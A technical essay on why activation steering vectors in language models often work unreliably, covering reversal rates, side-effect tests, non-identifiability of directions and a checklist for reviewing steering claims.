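Steering can succeed on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. If a vector meant to increase the model's preference for flattery changes it by +2, +2 and −1 on three prompts, the average effect is +1, but the preference fell on one of the three.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs for every behaviour they studied, and was negative on some inputs. They also found that models were easier to steer towards certain answer positions or tokens. A vector that seems to increase flattery may partly be making the model more likely to answer "A". Researchers can check for this by swapping the order of the answers.

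In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed mean differences for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B. They then measured how steering with them changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The gap moved the wrong way on about a third of the inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

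The test counts even a tiny move in the wrong direction as a reversal, so a reversal doesn't mean that the model changed its answer. But a vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably move about half the inputs the wrong way, so the datasets with reversal rates near 50% show no useful control.

Two measurements on the contrast data predicted which datasets would steer reliably. The first is agreement, the average cosine between the mean difference and the individual differences it summarises. The second is how well the two classes separate when scored along the mean difference:

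d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average scores of the positive and negative texts, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 and 2, d′ is 2 when both standard deviations are 1, but only 0.5 when both are 4, because the classes then overlap heavily. Higher agreement and higher d′ were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun and colleagues used one method throughout and found that separation predicted how well different behaviours could be steered. A low d′ is therefore a good reason to distrust a mean difference. However, AXBENCH compared methods on the same concepts, and the linear probe separated the classes well but steered worst, so a high score for a probe is no reason to steer with it.

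Collecting more pairs is unlikely to fix the problem. In the thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.95 for most datasets. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity a little, but the vectors had clearly stabilised while still being unreliable. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Seven ways of writing the contrast prompts gave average reversal rates between 29% and 43%, and none was clearly best. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours aren't close to a single direction in the model, so no fixed vector can work for every input. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) also starts by observing that the same vector works on one sample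 and fails on the next, and argues against expecting one global direction.

All of Braun's figures come from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. For open-ended replies, a researcher can run an equivalent test by scoring each prompt with and without steering, several times if the replies vary, and reporting how many prompts had worse scores with steering. The test should include prompts worded differently from the contrast data, since steering vectors often transfer poorly when the prompt changes. It also has to use the model that the researcher plans to steer. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that earlier studies of steering mostly reported results on only a few models.

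### Side effects

The first side effect to look for is broken text, and simple detectors miss much of it. They typically flag replies that are very short or repeat one word many times in a row, but not replies that keep repeating whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added their three Qwen features together, words about consciousness and existence appeared in 89% of recipes and car instructions. The usual detector found no broken replies in that setting, but vocabulary variety was about a third of normal and every reply failed a stricter repetition test.

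That stricter test takes little compute. It divides the number of different words in a reply by the total number of words, and checks whether any sequence of five words occurs twice. Researchers should compare the results with those for unsteered replies to the same prompts, because a list of instructions naturally repeats more than an essay. Another common test measures the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. This can mislead, because repetitive text is often highly probable, while a successful change of style makes the text less probable.

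The refusal rate also depends on how broken replies are counted. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as broken before calculating refusal rates. Suppose 40 of 100 steered replies are gibberish and 30 of the other 60 refuse. The refusal rate is 50% if the gibberish is left out and 30% if it counts as failure. Someone deciding whether to deploy the direction needs the second number.

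A steered model can write fluently and still go off topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature for encyclopedic talk about science and AI. Such talk then appeared in 50% to 80% of replies on unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. The vocabulary was at least as varied as normal and 83% of the replies passed the strict test, so only a test on unrelated tasks could have caught the problem.

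General ability should be tested separately, because a fluent reply can still contain worse reasoning. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Durmus and colleagues that found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths, outside which the model's capabilities declined. Running a benchmark of ordinary questions with and without the vector, at the strength chosen for use, gives a rough measure of the loss. In Phi-3 Mini, steering with the refusal features lowered performance on a test of this kind, even on safe questions.

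Related behaviours are the most likely to change by accident. Tests of a flattery vector should therefore measure false agreement, warmth, response length and honesty, and tests of a caution vector should include harmless requests that look harmful. The tests should cover both the model's behaviour and its self-reports, because Kocielnik and colleagues found in their gambling study that the two can change separately.

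### What a working direction reveals about the model

A direction can pass all the tests described so far and still not be the one the model uses. This may not matter to someone who only wants less flattery, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the vector *is* the model's concept of flattery.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for caution. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

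αJv

where J is a table of gradients, one for each output score. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. In a toy model whose later layers respond only to the first of two entries, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.32. There are infinitely many such vectors, and no test of the output can pick out the model's own.

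The proof covers only small pushes, and it requires directions that have no effect on the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from the axes along which activations hardly vary. This evidence is indirect because a model could respond strongly to a change that rarely occurs naturally.

To test the idea more directly, they computed mean differences for five traits, such as politeness and formality, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to each. They compared the replies produced with the original and altered vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible, and the average was 0.119 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.131 in Qwen2.5 3B. In another test with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, so the altered vectors worked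 almost as well as the originals, but not identically.

How surprising this is depends on the length of the original vector v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect little to change.

In a second experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared mean differences with vectors found by principal component analysis, which differed much more in direction. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the differences in scores were small, with Cohen's d below 0.27. The extreme case, for sentiment in Llama, is hard to interpret because two vectors that point in largely opposite directions may get similar scores either because they have the same effect or because neither has much effect. Only a comparison with unsteered replies can separate these explanations. Braun's study gives better evidence that vectors with different directions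 can work equally well. Its vectors from seven prompt types had cosines as low as 0.07 with one another, but all of them had a positive effect on average and they performed about equally well.

A mismatch between a direction and the sparse autoencoder features for its concept is another warning sign, though an ambiguous one. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts into features of Gemma 2 2B. The feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors may not represent the concepts, but the mismatch could also arise because many AXBENCH labels describe their features poorly, and because feeding a mean difference directly into an encoder gives misleading features.

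Better evidence comes from the model's own activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) works with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task without being told what it is. *The Imposters Among Us* gives an example: a vector taken from examples such as "March, June" and "April, July" makes the model answer "February" with "May". The 2026 study compares prompts whose examples are correct with prompts whose examples have been shuffled, and then runs two tests on the shuffled ones:

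- **Patching:** replace the activation with the one from the matching correct prompt. If the model now answers correctly, the activation at that place contains enough information to produce the answer.
- **Steering at natural scale:** add the steering vector, but only as strongly as the activations of the correct and shuffled prompts naturally differ. If the vector works only when it is much longer than that, it shows what can push the model towards the answer, not how the model normally gets there.

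The same tests can be used for behaviours such as flattery. One could patch in the activation from a prompt that elicits flattery, then check whether the vector still works when scaled to the usual difference in activations between flattering and plain replies.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt's experiments from November 2026 raise a harder problem, because they suggest that a direction may have no fixed meaning. In one experiment, a single vector steered towards a different task at each of four strengths, without producing the other three. One of these tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Adding a vector for flattery to one for brevity could therefore, in principle, produce some other behaviour instead.

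Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting each one to make example replies more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. One objection is that this search can find directions the model never uses, whereas a mean difference or a decoder vector comes from activations that really occur. If so, the experiments show only that one can construct a strange vector, and ordinary directions may still behave linearly.

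Hewitt replies that nobody has shown mean differences or decoder vectors to be more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, which the model may never produce. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may exist, but anyone who relies on the distinction should provide one and show that it excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt also grants that the results don't rule out some directions being truly linear, but argues against assuming that any given direction is linear without testing it.

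Hewitt also claims that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean differences while preserving text quality, citing two earlier papers and a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. The AXBENCH results also support this: ReFT-r1 steered more than twice as well as the mean difference on the same training examples. However, training involves more choices that can go wrong. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) lists the form of the intervention, the training objective, where the intervention acts, and settings such as strength.

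Better steering doesn't settle the dispute about naturalness, because a vector optimised for its effect could work through a mechanism that the model rarely uses. Hewitt searched specifically for vectors that break the linear picture. The Gemma disclaimer feature's switch to "we" was found without such a search, which suggests that milder unexpected effects also occur in ordinary directions. Both sides of the argument support testing a direction at every strength at which it will be used, and testing directions together if they will be used together.

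### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing another person's direction can ask:

1. Did each method get its own sweep of strengths, and do the final scores come from prompts that played no part in choosing the strength?
2. Does the direction beat several random ones that turn and lengthen the activations by the same amount?
3. On what share of inputs did steering make things worse, and does that share rise when the prompts are reworded?
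4. Do broken replies count as failures, and would the test for broken text catch repeated phrases?
5. What happened to general ability, unrelated tasks and the behaviours most like the target?
6. If the direction is a detector, how many false alarms does it raise on real traffic, where the behaviour is rare?
7. If the direction came from a feature, did someone confirm its effect by steering, or only read its label?
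8. Does the write-up claim that the direction causes the behaviour, or that the model itself uses it? The second claim needs evidence from the model's own activations at their natural size.
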